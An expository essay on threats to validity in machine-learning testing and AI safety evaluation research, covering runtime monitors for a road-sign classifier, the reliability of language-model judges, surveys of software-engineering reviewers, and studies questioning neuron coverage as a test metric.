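# Threats to Validity in Research on Machine-Learning Testing and AI Safety Evaluation

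## The four kinds of validity and the systems under study

A threat to validity is a specific way in which a study's conclusion could be wrong even though the researchers recorded their data correctly. Social scientists developed the idea for experiments on people, in fields such as education and public health. Software engineers borrowed it, and it now appears in research on testing neural networks and measuring the safety of language models. In *Threats to Validity in Empirical Software Security Research*, Cruzes and ben Othmane reduce it to the question of how the results might be wrong, and they separate this from the larger question of how the research might be bad. The two questions differ because a dull study of a trivial problem can still reach a true conclusion.

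Suppose a research group trains a program to recognise road signs in camera images. The program sometimes gets a sign wrong, so the group builds two monitors, A and B, that each raise an alarm when a prediction looks doubtful. In a test, A catches 70% of the program's errors and B catches 60%. The group concludes that A makes the car safer. Even if the counts are correct, this conclusion could be wrong for four largely unrelated reasons. The errors that A catches may not be the dangerous ones. The group may have put more effort into A than into B. The result may hold only for these images. Or A may have done better by chance.

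### The parts of such a study

The program that reads the signs is a classifier. For each image, it gives every kind of sign a score, and the scores add up to 1, so people read them as probabilities. The sign with the highest score is the prediction. Training repeatedly adjusts the network's internal settings until the predictions fit the labels on a large collection of example images. The scores are less trustworthy than the word "probabilities" suggests. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss point out in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) that a change in weather or light can produce a wrong prediction with a high score, or a right one with a low score.

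To find out how often the classifier errs, the group needs a test set of images that someone has labelled and that the group kept out of training. Researchers call these labels the ground truth, meaning only that they treat them as correct when scoring a method. Anglin (2025), in *Addressing Threats to Validity in Supervised Machine Learning*, notes that machine-learning work often gives labelling little attention, although a model that learns from human labels can at best reproduce them. If an annotator typed 50 under a picture of a 60 sign, the classifier's correct answer would count as an error, and a monitor that flagged that answer would get credit for a false alarm.

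Labels also cost money. A car maker may have millions of unlabelled images but a budget for only a few thousand labels, and a test-selection method picks which images to label. A method that ranks the whole pool, putting the inputs likely to reveal failures first, is usually called test prioritisation. One simple method ranks images by the classifier's highest class probability, lowest first.

A runtime monitor does its work later, with the car on the road and no labels at hand. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, describe it as a safety component close to the perception software that raises an alert on hazardous errors, so that the rest of the system can change what it does (brake, for instance). They want a good monitor to reduce hazardous situations without stopping the system from doing its job. A percentage of errors caught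 leaves the job out altogether, which is why the full counts matter. Say the test set has 1,000 images and the classifier gets 100 of them wrong:

| | A: alarm | A: no alarm | B: alarm | B: no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier wrong (100 images) | 70 | 30 | 60 | 40 |
| Classifier right (900 images) | 180 | 720 | 45 | 855 |

Recall is the share of the classifier's errors on which a monitor raises the alarm, 70 of 100 for A and 60 of 100 for B. The false-positive rate is the share of correct predictions that set off the alarm, 180 of 900 for A (20%) and 45 of 900 for B (5%). Precision is the share of alarms that concern a real error, 70 of 250 for A (28%) and 60 of 105 for B (57%). A catches ten more errors than B but raises 135 more false alarms, which can't be inferred from the recall figures alone. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical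 Systems* (2023) describes the limiting case, a monitor so strict that every input triggers a warning, which makes the network safe but leaves it performing badly. On these 1,000 images, such a monitor would have a recall of 100% and a precision of 10%.

### Four ways for the conclusion to fail

*Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference* (Shadish, Cook and Campbell, 2002) gives the standard definitions. It defines validity as the approximate truth of an inference. Validity is therefore a property of the inference, not the design, so calling an experiment "valid" means little until somebody names the conclusion. For example, it is valid to conclude that A raised the alarm on 70 of these 100 errors, but concluding that A makes the car safer requires much more evidence.

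Construct validity concerns whether a measure captures the concept named in the claim. The group wrote "safer" but counted errors. The error count is a proxy, a quantity that researchers measure in place of the one they care about, and for road signs it is a rough one. Guerin and colleagues observe that reading a 30 limit as a 20 limit is much less serious than reading a stop sign as a 30 limit. Suppose ten of the classifier's 100 errors are misread stop signs, and A catches four of those while B catches nine. B would then be the better choice, even though every count in the table stays the same.

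Real monitors' results also depend on whether a study counts all detector mistakes or only the dangerous ones. Guerin and colleagues tested a monitor on a simulated car that had to brake for a pedestrian. It dealt with about three quarters of the hazard when they counted every mistake by the pedestrian detector, but when they counted collisions, it prevented half and cut the amount of driving by 80%. Salvi and colleagues compared several monitors for an object detector. A decision tree was slightly better than naive Bayes, a simpler statistical classifier, at catching missed objects, but worse at catching the misses that would have led to a crash into a stopped car. Those dangerous misses made up only about 0.5% of the images, so the ranking by danger rests on a handful of cases.

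Internal validity concerns whether the claimed cause produced the result. The group credits A's design for the ten-point gap. But suppose they spent a month tuning A's settings and ran B as downloaded. The tuning is then a confounder, a factor other than the one under study that could explain the difference. It could easily account for the whole gap here, because B raises far fewer alarms than A, and a looser alarm threshold would probably raise B's recall, perhaps above A's.

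Confounders are harder to spot when nobody ran an experiment. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk et al., 2026) gives the example of newer families of language models, which reach a given benchmark score with much less computing than older ones. Better architectures could explain this, but developers also tuned their training data towards benchmark tasks over the same years, and a plot of scores against dates cannot separate the two effects.

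The usual precaution is to hold everything else fixed. *Improving Vulnerability Inspection Efficiency Using Active Learning* (2018), a study of ways to find security flaws in software, used the same dataset and settings for all the treatments it compared. This helps, but identical settings can favour the method they were originally chosen for.

Not every confounder weakens a study's conclusion. Shadish and colleagues tell researchers to ask how a threat would apply in their study, whether it is plausible or merely possible, and whether it would bias the result in the direction observed. If the group had spent its month on B and still found A ahead, the unequal effort would have strengthened the case for A.

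External validity concerns whether a result holds for other models, data, people and settings. The group used one dataset, say German signs in daylight. Snow or darkness could reverse the monitors' ranking, and the group could not tell this from its results table. Guerin and colleagues hold that a monitor's score applies to one particular model in one particular range of operating conditions, and they doubt that an evaluation independent of model and application is realistic for safety-critical systems.

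External and construct validity can be hard to tell apart, since both involve inferring something beyond what the researchers observed. König and colleagues distinguish them by whether the causal question stays the same. If researchers test a change in training on a small model and apply the result to a large one, the question is the same and only the model differs, so the concern is external validity. If they save money by scoring a model on a small part of a benchmark instead of all of it, they may be answering a different question, which is a problem of construct validity.

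Conclusion validity, which many researchers call statistical conclusion validity, depends on whether the statistics support the relation that the study claims. The group trained its classifier only once, so its result could be due to chance. Training typically starts from random numbers and takes the images in random order, so a second run would give a somewhat different classifier with different errors, and B might do better on those. For this reason, the security-flaw study ran each simulation 30 times with different random seeds, the starting values for a computer's random choices.

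Even for the one classifier, 100 errors is a small sample. A significance test gives a p-value, which is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real difference. By convention, researchers call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05. For 70 against 60 out of 100, a simple test of two proportions gives about 0.14, so chance could still explain the difference. A paired test would suit the data better because both monitors faced the same images, but it requires knowing which errors each monitor caught. No p-value from these counts can account for variation between training runs, because there was only one run.

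### Reliability, and judges that agree with each other

A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, whether or not that result is correct. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats sampling variation as a problem of reliability and systematic mismeasurement as a problem of validity. The distinction matters a great deal in evaluating language models, because the measuring instrument is often a language model too.

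A typical safety evaluation sends a language model a list of prompts that ask for something harmful, often in a disguised form meant to get round the model's training. A judge then marks whether each response shows the unwanted behaviour. The judge can be a person, a simple rule that searches for certain words, or another language model. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that the judge marks as showing that behaviour. The rate therefore depends on the judge, much as the results of the road-sign study depend on the labels.

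Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 language models as judges of which of two answers is better. They repeated the same comparisons several times and also swapped the order of the answers. Two of the judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored above 0.95 for agreement with themselves (1 would be perfect) while showing a marked preference for one position. With Qwen, the answer in the favoured position won about 69% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from an unbiased judge. A judge that always picked the first answer would agree with itself perfectly, even though its verdicts would have nothing to do with the quality of the answers.

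Agreement with human labels also needs care, because raters can agree by chance. Two raters who each mark 90% of responses as safe at random will agree on about 82% of all responses. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then dividing by one minus the agreement expected by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On MT-Bench, a widely used set of comparisons with human verdicts, Norman and colleagues found that a judge with 85% raw agreement has a kappa of only about 0.48.

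Agreement among several judges does not show that their verdicts are right, either. Judges often disagree. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that different judges gave contrasting verdicts on the same input, and that the extent of this disagreement varied with the safety criterion. Judges that agree can still be wrong. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three model judges scored legal reasoning about human-rights cases. On comprehensiveness, they agreed with one another far more than three human annotators did (0.41 against 0.09, on a scale like kappa's), yet each judge's correlation with the average human score was only 0.16 to 0.33. Correlation measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no such tendency.

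The researchers interpret this as a pattern that the models share and people do not. They may be right, but the humans agreed with each other at only 0.09, so their judgments are too noisy for any judge to match closely.

*Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) describes a case in which two panels of people rated the same 1,600 summaries. One judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the three experts and at 0.03 to 0.07 with the five crowdworkers. Noise is unlikely to explain the gap, because each panel's combined ratings were reliable. Whether that judge counts as valid therefore depends on whose ratings serve as ground truth. This choice can matter for safety, because judges can be more lenient than some experts. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), all four model judges approved more answers than the stricter clinician did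 on the same 50 items.

A measure can also be valid but unreliable. Suppose the road-sign group drives for one afternoon with each monitor and counts near-collisions. That count is close to what "safer" means, but it might be zero one afternoon and three the next. Driving on more afternoons would solve this problem, but repeating the same comparison would not correct a judge's fixed preference for the first answer.

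### Realistic settings and general results

A study has ecological validity if its setting resembles the real setting of use. People often confuse this with external validity. Shadish and colleagues warned against this in a footnote, adding that the term originally referred to a method of doing research with settings and participants that reflect the conditions of application, rather than to a kind of validity. In *Views on Internal and External Validity in Empirical Software Engineering*, Mailach, Siegmund and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two with the example of a study of working programmers at a single company. Such a study can be entirely realistic, but its findings may still not apply to any other company.

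The same goes for the monitors. If the group ran A and B for a month in one delivery firm's vans, on its ordinary routes, the setting would be very realistic, but the result might not hold in another city. Or the group could compare A and B on datasets from twelve countries with five classifiers, using only sharp photographs with the sign in the middle. If A did better every time, that result would generalise well across data and models. But A's lead might not last in a moving car, which receives a stream of blurred frames in which a sign grows from a few pixels.

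Realism also tends to reduce internal validity. Mailach and colleagues imagine researchers who want to know whether a feature of one programming style is easier to understand than its counterpart in another. The researchers could invent an artificial language in which only that feature varies, which would let them isolate its effect but teach them little about everyday programming. Or they could have people work in Haskell and Java, two real languages that differ in so many other ways that nobody could tell which difference caused the result. Software engineers have disagreed for years about which kind of study they prefer.

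## How software engineering adopted and disputed the four kinds (1957–2026)

Part of the disagreement comes from how the classification grew. Psychologists and education researchers built it over about fifty years, adding a new kind of validity when a common mistake didn't yet have a name. Software engineers then borrowed it, often for quite different types of studies.

### From psychological tests to software experiments

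Construct validity began as an idea about tests, not experiments. Between 1950 and 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association tried to settle what psychologists should investigate about a test before publishing it. Psychologists can check a test meant to predict job performance by comparing its scores with later performance. But they also used tests of traits such as anxiety, for which there was no universally accepted measure to compare the scores with. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, explained how to argue for a test in that situation.

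In their example, scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. That is enough for predicting sweating, but it doesn't show that the test measures proneness to anxiety, because the test might measure academic ambition instead. The researcher therefore looks for results that would distinguish the two explanations. If the scores also correlate with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is (0.45) and with how much painful electric shocks impair the student's thinking (0.55), but not with social class or career aims, ambition becomes an unlikely explanation.

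Cronbach and Meehl also pointed out that a measure can become more trustworthy than the standard that first justified it. People came to trust the mercury thermometer partly because it agreed with their sense of touch, but nobody would now correct a thermometer by touch. An automatic measure could likewise become more trustworthy than the human labels used to validate it, so a disagreement between them doesn't by itself show which is wrong.

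Donald Campbell, a psychologist, separated internal from external validity in 1957. In *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*, Campbell and Stanley (1963) developed the distinction for research on teaching. The statistical tradition of the time assumed that experimenters fully controlled who received which treatment, but schools rarely allow such control. Campbell and Stanley therefore examined 16 study designs, many of them imperfect, against 12 threats to validity.

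Eight of those threats concern internal validity, which for Campbell and Stanley meant whether the treatment made a difference in this experiment. For instance, pupils grow older during a study, or the markers change their standards between the two tests. Pupils chosen for very low scores also tend to score higher the next time without any help, because bad luck contributed to their low scores. Similarly, when a team retrains a language model and retests it on the prompts where it did worst, some of the improvement will be due to luck if the model's answers vary from run to run.

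The other four threats concern external validity, which then covered the populations, settings, treatments and measures to which an effect extends. Cook and Campbell divided validity more finely in *Quasi-experimentation* (1979). They added statistical conclusion validity because researchers need to know that two things are related before asking whether one caused the other. They also brought in construct validity and applied it to the whole experiment, since a treatment can misrepresent the concept in the claim just as a measure can. Dannels (2018) pairs conclusion validity with internal validity, and construct validity with external validity.

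In 2002, Shadish and colleagues kept all four kinds but described two of them as forms of generalisation. They described construct validity as generalisation by representation, such as whether the road-sign group's error counts represent danger. They described external validity as generalisation by extrapolation, such as whether the monitors' ranking still holds in snow.

Software engineers mostly learned the scheme from *Experimentation in Software Engineering*, a textbook that Wohlin and five colleagues published in 2000. Wyrich and Apel (2024), in *Evidence Tetris in the Pixelated World of Validity Threats*, attribute much of its spread to that book and to reporting guidelines by Jedlitschka and colleagues, both of which built on Cook and Campbell. The textbook gave new experimenters a vocabulary for what could go wrong. Researchers still organise their papers by the scheme, as in *Investigating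 the Use of LLMs for Evidence Briefings Generation in Software Engineering* (2025) and *Teaching Practically Relevant Research Problem Formulation in Software Engineering* (2026). But the textbook's list of threats suits controlled experiments, and software engineers also do surveys, case studies and literature reviews.

### Which kind should come first

Campbell and Stanley called internal validity the "sine qua non" because an experiment means nothing without it. They also admitted that features that strengthen internal validity often weaken external validity, so researchers regularly have to choose between the two.

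Siegmund, Siegmund and Apel (2015), in the original *Views on Internal and External Validity in Empirical Software Engineering*, illustrate the choice between internal and external validity with an experiment by Hanenberg. He tested whether static type systems, which catch certain errors before a program runs, change how long development takes. He built a programming language and an editor in versions that differed only in the type system, and gave two small tasks to students with similar experience. If one group was faster, the only plausible explanations were the type system and chance.

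If he had compared Haskell with Java instead, nobody could have said which other languages would share any advantage he found. This is the best argument for putting internal validity first, because researchers can't tell what an effect needs in order to happen again if they don't know what produced it. One reviewer in Mailach and colleagues' survey added that studies with too many uncontrolled factors may only repeat a research community's existing biases.

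A company can't use Hanenberg's result to decide whether to change languages, because no company uses his language. The effect of the type system might also be tiny beside that of good libraries or experienced colleagues, and it might be different in a program of a million lines. Those who put external validity first can also answer the argument about unknown causes. If a tool has helped thirty varied companies, it will probably help the thirty-first, even if nobody can explain why it works. Doctors likewise prescribed aspirin for decades because it helped patients, before anyone could explain how.

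That answer holds only if the tool helped the thirty companies. They may already have been improving when they bought it. In that case, their successes are little evidence that the tool would help a thirty-first company, and the weakness is one of internal validity after all. So for causal claims, I think Campbell and Stanley were right to put internal validity first.

Many claims, though, are not about causes. For example, "This monitor missed 30% of the classifier's errors on our delivery routes last month" describes what happened, and the most important question is whether next month's routes will resemble last month's.

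Several reviewers wanted a tightly controlled study first, to isolate the effect, then wider and more realistic ones to see how far it extends. Campbell and Stanley expected science to work this way and warned against hoping for a single decisive experiment. But this approach depends on researchers running the later studies. Siegmund and colleagues found 32 replications among 381 empirical papers from leading venues, only seven of them clearly by a different group. Mailach and colleagues wonder whether replication suits fast-moving areas, since a finding may be out of date before anyone repeats the study. That is a serious worry for research on AI models, which developers replace every few months.

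### What reviewers prefer

In May 2014, Siegmund and colleagues surveyed the people who accept and reject papers. They emailed 807 members of programme committees and editorial boards, and they report the views of 79. The questionnaire described two ways to study whether programmers understand functional or object-oriented code more easily, one maximising internal validity and the other external validity. Overall, 51% favoured external validity, 20% favoured internal validity and 29% wanted a balance. One reviewer would have rejected the internally valid study because it "would show no value at all to SE community". Siegmund and colleagues concluded that acceptance depended partly on which reviewers a paper happened to get.

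The reviewers also disagreed about studies without human participants, which include most tests of neural networks. Some thought that such studies should maximise internal validity because researchers can inspect software completely, which they cannot do with people. Others drew the opposite conclusion because, without participants adding noise, researchers can test on realistic systems at full scale.

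Mailach and colleagues repeated the survey with 68 reviewers who had served between 2021 and 2024. External validity was still the favourite, by a slightly smaller margin, and no change in the reviewers' preferences was statistically significant. This is weak evidence that opinions stayed the same. With 79 people in one group and 68 in the other, a share near 50% would have to move by about 16 percentage points to be significant in a simple test. Both surveys probably also attracted people with an unusual interest in research methods. The written answers did change somewhat. A few people in 2014 had denied that there was a trade-off, but nobody did in the newer survey.

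In both surveys, many reviewers took "externally valid" to mean "realistic", which confuses external with ecological validity. The 2014 questionnaire may have encouraged this, because it described the externally valid option as a practical, everyday setting. Mailach and colleagues removed that wording, but the confusion persisted. They defined ecological validity only at the end, when respondents could no longer change their earlier answers, and several then admitted mixing up the two. Most respondents wanted more ecological validity, and were more willing to sacrifice internal validity than external validity to get it.

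### What researchers write about threats

Most guidelines tell software engineers to include a "threats to validity" section. Verdecchia, Engström and colleagues (2023), in *Threats to Validity in Software Engineering Research*, complain that these sections have become laundry lists in which trivial threats crowd out important ones. They say authors go through Wohlin's categories one by one, even in literature reviews, where the categories barely apply. Authors often write the section last, when it is too late to change the study, and reviewers sometimes demand that they discuss irrelevant threats. Verdecchia and colleagues based these claims on their own experience as authors, reviewers and editors, so the claims needed checking.

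Four of the five then did the checking themselves. In *Threats to Validity in Software Engineering*, Lago, Runeson and colleagues (2024) read 91 papers that won distinguished-paper awards at the field's leading conference between 2014 and 2023. They judged that 20 papers discussed threats in depth, 51 made mostly general remarks that would fit any study of the same type, and 20 had no discussion. Only eight papers raised threats while describing the study's design, and only two discussed trade-offs between threats. Thirty-four papers mentioned internal validity, and four mentioned conclusion validity. Discussions of threats were no better in the later papers than in the earlier ones.

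Calling a discussion "shallow" is subjective, and the researchers who did so had already published the complaint they were testing. Each of them classified a separate quarter of the papers and discussed only the borderline cases with the others. Simpler counts, such as the 30 papers with no threats section, are harder to dispute. Even so, what researchers write is a proxy for what they did, since a team could deal with a threat thoroughly in its design and never mention it.

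Sjøberg and Bergersen (2023), in *Improving the Reporting of Threats to Construct Validity*, looked more closely at one of the four kinds, construct validity. They divided the discussions of it in 83 journal articles on experiments with people into 310 segments. About three-fifths of the segments concerned something else, most often internal validity, and 40% of the articles named no threat to construct validity.

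These figures depend on a narrow definition of construct validity, as Sjøberg and Bergersen acknowledge. For example, if participants guess what an experiment is for and try to please the researcher, Sjøberg and Bergersen count this as a problem of internal validity, because the guessing is a second possible cause of the result. Cook and Campbell had counted some threats of this type under construct validity, which also makes sense, because what the researcher calls "the new tool" is really the tool plus the participants' expectations. This difference in definitions does less to explain why 24 of the 36 articles that defined construct validity went on to discuss it in a way that didn't fit their own definition.

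Newer papers have similar problems. *Investigating the Use of LLMs for Evidence Briefings Generation in Software Engineering* lists changes to a language model's prompt and settings under construct validity because they could make the results less consistent, which is a matter of reliability. Misclassifying a threat does little harm by itself, but it can lead authors to think they have addressed construct validity when they never asked whether their measure captures the concept.

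In *Reimagining Studies' Replication*, Azevedo, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2025) compared 83 papers reporting replications with the 126 original studies and came to the more hopeful conclusion that the replications reported threats more often. However, they had excluded 41 replication papers for lacking a clear threats section, while keeping original studies that lacked one. The last column below shows the result of adding those 41 papers back, assuming none of them named any threats.

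| Kind of threat | Original studies | Replications, as reported | Replications, with the 41 restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| External | 57.1% | 76.2% | 51.2% |
| Internal | 50.0% | 69.0% | 46.4% |
| Construct | 40.5% | 46.4% | 31.2% |
| Conclusion | 19.8% | 28.6% | 19.2% |

On that assumption, the replications do worse in every row. The assumption is harsh, since some of the 41 may have mentioned threats elsewhere in the text. But the true figures could lie anywhere between the last two columns, so the comparison can't show that replicators are more careful.

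Azevedo and colleagues also found that replications tended to name the same kinds of threat as the originals, with correlations between 0.32 and 0.44. Similar studies do face similar threats, which may explain some of the overlap, but one reviewer in Mailach's survey said that authors copy these sections from paper to paper without much thought.

### Whether to keep the section

The two surveys of reviewers give a good reason to keep the threats section. In theirs, Siegmund and colleagues admitted that their wording might have led people to confuse external validity with realism. Mailach and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the first survey, changed the wording and found the same confusion. The admission was specific enough to test, which made it much more useful than a general remark that "the questions may have influenced the answers" would have been.

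*Notes On Writing Effective Empirical Software Engineering Papers* (2025) likewise recommends keeping the section, but asks authors to state which threats remain and how likely each is to affect the results, instead of listing only those they have dealt with. Robillard and colleagues, whose proposal Lago and colleagues summarise, would rather have researchers report the decisions they faced, the alternatives and the reasons for their choices. This would help with the dispute over priority, because readers could see what a study gave up for control or realism.

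Either approach requires authors to be candid, which they have reason to avoid. Lago and colleagues point out that an honest account of a study's weaknesses gives an unsympathetic reviewer easy grounds for rejection. Most of the reviewers in Mailach's survey said they wouldn't reject a paper merely for favouring the wrong kind of validity, and that they looked for a reasonable discussion of threats. They may act differently when they review.

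Wyrich and Apel are concerned instead that authors and reviewers rely on intuition to judge which threats matter. Researchers who study how people understand code have discussed more than fifty categories of threat, far too many for one experiment to address. Wyrich and Apel propose an approach they call Evidence Tetris, in which researchers in each area would collect the threats most often raised, combine the existing evidence on whether those threats change results, and use it to design and defend new studies.

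Muñoz Barón and colleagues had already done the second step for the three threats that researchers raise most often about code-comprehension experiments: programming experience, program length and comprehension measures. The evidence was less clear-cut than researchers had assumed. Experience may distort the results of one kind of study but make no difference in another. Reviewers who reject every experiment on students therefore go beyond the evidence, as do authors who dismiss the concern for all studies. Both need to find the earlier studies that most resemble the one in question.

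A strict demand for evidence would cause problems, because new research areas have little to cite and the most damaging threat may be one nobody has studied. Wyrich and Apel accept that researchers still need intuition, and they note that some researchers value the threats section as a place to speculate. They ask researchers to cite evidence where it exists. If there is none, a researcher can study the suspected threat, as Wagner and Wyrich did when they investigated whether intelligence and personality affect how well people understand code.

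## Neuron coverage and what counts as a fault (2017–2026)

Researchers did study the suspected threat in the case of neuron coverage. In 2017, a group of computer scientists proposed this measure of how thoroughly a set of inputs tests a neural network. Others adopted it, but when several groups checked, test sets with higher coverage mostly didn't find more errors. The checks also cast doubt on some of the errors themselves, because people couldn't read some of the images that researchers had counted as failures and would have given others a different label.

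### From code coverage to neuron coverage

In ordinary software testing, code coverage measures how much of a program the tests have run, such as the percentage of its lines that at least one test has executed. A test can't reveal a bug in a line it never runs, so low coverage is a warning. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a program that fails for only one input among about four billion. Random tests would almost certainly miss that input, but a tester who noticed that a line had never run could look for an input that reaches it.

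Code coverage is little use for a neural network, because the program runs the same few lines for every image and the network's behaviour depends on numbers it learned in training. When Pei and colleagues gave ten random inputs to each of 15 networks, the inputs executed all of the code every time. They therefore counted neurons, the units that each combine numbers from the previous layer of the network into a single output. They treated a neuron with a high output as the counterpart of a line of code that has run.

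Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one input in the test set. In symbols, for a network with neurons N, a test set T and a threshold t:

NC(T) = |{n ∈ N : out(n, x) > t for at least one x ∈ T}| ÷ |N|

Here out(n, x) is the output of neuron n for input x, and the vertical bars count the members of a set. (The formula in *DeepXplore* has "for all" in place of "for at least one", but Pei and colleagues' explanation and results fit the version above.) Take a network with four neurons and a test set of three images:

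| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Image 2 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Image 3 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

With a threshold of 0.5, image 1 activates neurons 1 and 3, so coverage is 2/4, or 50%. Image 2 adds neuron 2, which brings coverage to 75%. Image 3 adds nothing, because neuron 4 reaches only 0.4. With a threshold of 0.3, the same three images would cover all four neurons, and with 0.75 they would cover only two.

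Adding an image can never lower neuron coverage. The calculation also doesn't use labels, so coverage could be the same whether the network gets every image right or every image wrong.

### The evidence in DeepXplore

MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, has a standard test set of 10,000 images. Pei and colleagues rescaled the neurons' outputs to run from 0 to 1 within each layer and set the coverage threshold at 0.75. The whole test set then covered 57.7% of the neurons (30 of 52) in LeNet-1, a very small network, 76.4% (113 of 148) in LeNet-4, and 83.6% (224 of 268) in LeNet-5. Pei and colleagues argue that ordinary test sets leave many of a network's learned rules untested.

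The 22 uncovered neurons in LeNet-1 may hold such rules, or their outputs may just never be large. Testing can also be incomplete at full coverage. On three networks that detect malicious PDF files, the ordinary test set reached 100% coverage. DeepXplore, the group's tool for generating test inputs, still found between 789 and 1,253 inputs per network on which the networks disagreed.

A comparison of pairs of digit images gives better support for neuron coverage. In LeNet-5, each image activated about 84 neurons. On average, two images of the same digit shared 74 of these, and two images of different digits shared 46. Coverage therefore reflects some of the variety in a test set, but this comparison does not show whether that variety helps to find errors.

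DeepXplore alters an ordinary image, for instance by darkening it, both to make one network disagree with the others and to activate a neuron that no earlier input has activated. Pei and colleagues ran it on MNIST three times with the second aim and three times without it. Adding the second aim raised neuron coverage by only about one percentage point, and the number of disagreements fell each time, from 871 to 776 in the first comparison. They explain that many of the extra disagreements were near-duplicates, and that the images were more diverse when the tool also aimed for coverage. However, they measured diversity as the average difference in pixel values between the generated images and the originals, so a tool that darkened every image heavily in the same way would score well.

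These figures fit the argument in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) that such tools probably find failures by searching for them directly, not by reaching high coverage.

### Test-set size as a confounder

Pei and colleagues' results illustrate how test-set size can produce a misleading correlation between neuron coverage and errors. Ten random MNIST images covered 32.7% of LeNet-1's neurons, and all 10,000 test images covered 57.7%. LeNet-1 misclassifies 1.67% of the test images, so ten random images would contain 0.17 errors on average, while the full set contains 167. Coverage and errors both rise as a random sample grows, which makes test-set size the confounder. Errors would correlate in the same way with any quantity that increases with the number of images, such as the total amount of ink in the digits.

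Earlier evaluations had this weakness. They often used adversarial images, which are altered slightly to make the network err. *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2020) describes how researchers measured the coverage of an ordinary test set, added an equal number of adversarial images and measured again. Coverage went up, and the researchers took this as evidence that coverage was related to adversarial images.

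Chen and colleagues repeated the procedure and added the missing comparison. They used a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and a finer coverage measure that divides each neuron's usual output range into 1,000 sections and counts how many the test set reaches. Adding 5,000 adversarial images to 5,000 ordinary ones raised coverage from 58.53% to 63.83%. Adding 5,000 more ordinary images instead raised it to 64.50%.

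They then held the size of the test sets fixed. For each of nine pairs of network and dataset, they built 500 test sets of 100 images, 500 sets of 500 and 500 sets of 1,000, mixing ordinary and adversarial images in random proportions. They did this separately for each method of making the adversarial images, which gave 29 combinations of network, dataset and method. For each combination, they calculated the correlation between a set's coverage and its share of adversarial images.

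With sets of 1,000 images, the correlations for DeepXplore's measure ranged from −0.86 to 0.34. For the 1,000-section measure, only one of the 29 correlations was at least moderately positive (0.4 or more), and 13 were significantly negative.

Fixing the size changes the result because it removes the rise that any extra image would have caused. The comparison then shows whether an adversarial image adds more coverage than an ordinary image would in its place. Chen and colleagues think it usually doesn't, because adversarial images lie in much the same regions as ordinary ones. A fixed size also matches the practical problem of a tester who can pay for 1,000 labels and must choose which 1,000 images to label.

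### Three more tests of the measure

In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) deliberately raised coverage. They modified two standard attacks, which are methods for making adversarial images, by adding a term that rewards spreading activity over more neurons. They generated 2,095 test sets of 100 images each and compared each set's coverage with its attack success rate, here the share of images the network got wrong.

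Combining eight networks, two attacks and four thresholds gave 64 combinations. Only two of the correlations were strongly positive, and 33 were negative. Changing the threshold could reverse the sign of the correlation. For one digit-reading network under one attack, the correlation was −0.67 at a threshold of 0 and 0.76 at a threshold of 0.2. Under the other attack, the correlation at a threshold of 0.2 was −0.16.

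The negative correlations are harder to interpret than the shortage of positive ones. When an attack aims both to fool the network and to spread activity across its neurons, more weight on the second aim leaves less for the first. As Harel-Canada and colleagues increased the weight on spreading activity from 0 to 100,000, the average success rate fell from 65% to 35%. A different second aim might also have lowered it. In their abstract, they write that higher coverage "leads to fewer defects detected", but this design can't support that causal claim. In the body of the paper, they more cautiously report a lack of correlation and warn against making coverage the target when generating tests.

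Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, studied what happens when a network is retrained on images it got wrong, the nearest equivalent to fixing the bugs that software testing finds. For each of eight networks, they added coverage-raising adversarial images to the training data, 250 at a time, until they had 11 training sets including the original. They retrained on each set and measured how the new networks performed under attack. Every correlation between coverage and these measurements lay between −0.4 and 0.4.

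With 11 training sets, a correlation for a single network must exceed about 0.6 to be statistically significant, so the design could miss a modest effect. But coverage rose with the amount of adversarial training data, which tends to make networks more robust. That confounder should have raised the correlation between coverage and robustness, but the correlation still wasn't strong.

*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) replicated this work, adding a larger network and a dataset of higher-resolution images. It confirmed another of Yan and colleagues' conclusions, that coverage-guided methods of generating test images were less effective than gradient-based attacks, both for uncovering defects and for making networks more robust. Gradient-based attacks calculate how changing each pixel would affect the network's error.

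The studies have different weaknesses, so their agreement is more convincing than any single study. For example, Chen and colleagues mixed ready-made images at random, so a trade-off between two aims can't explain their results.

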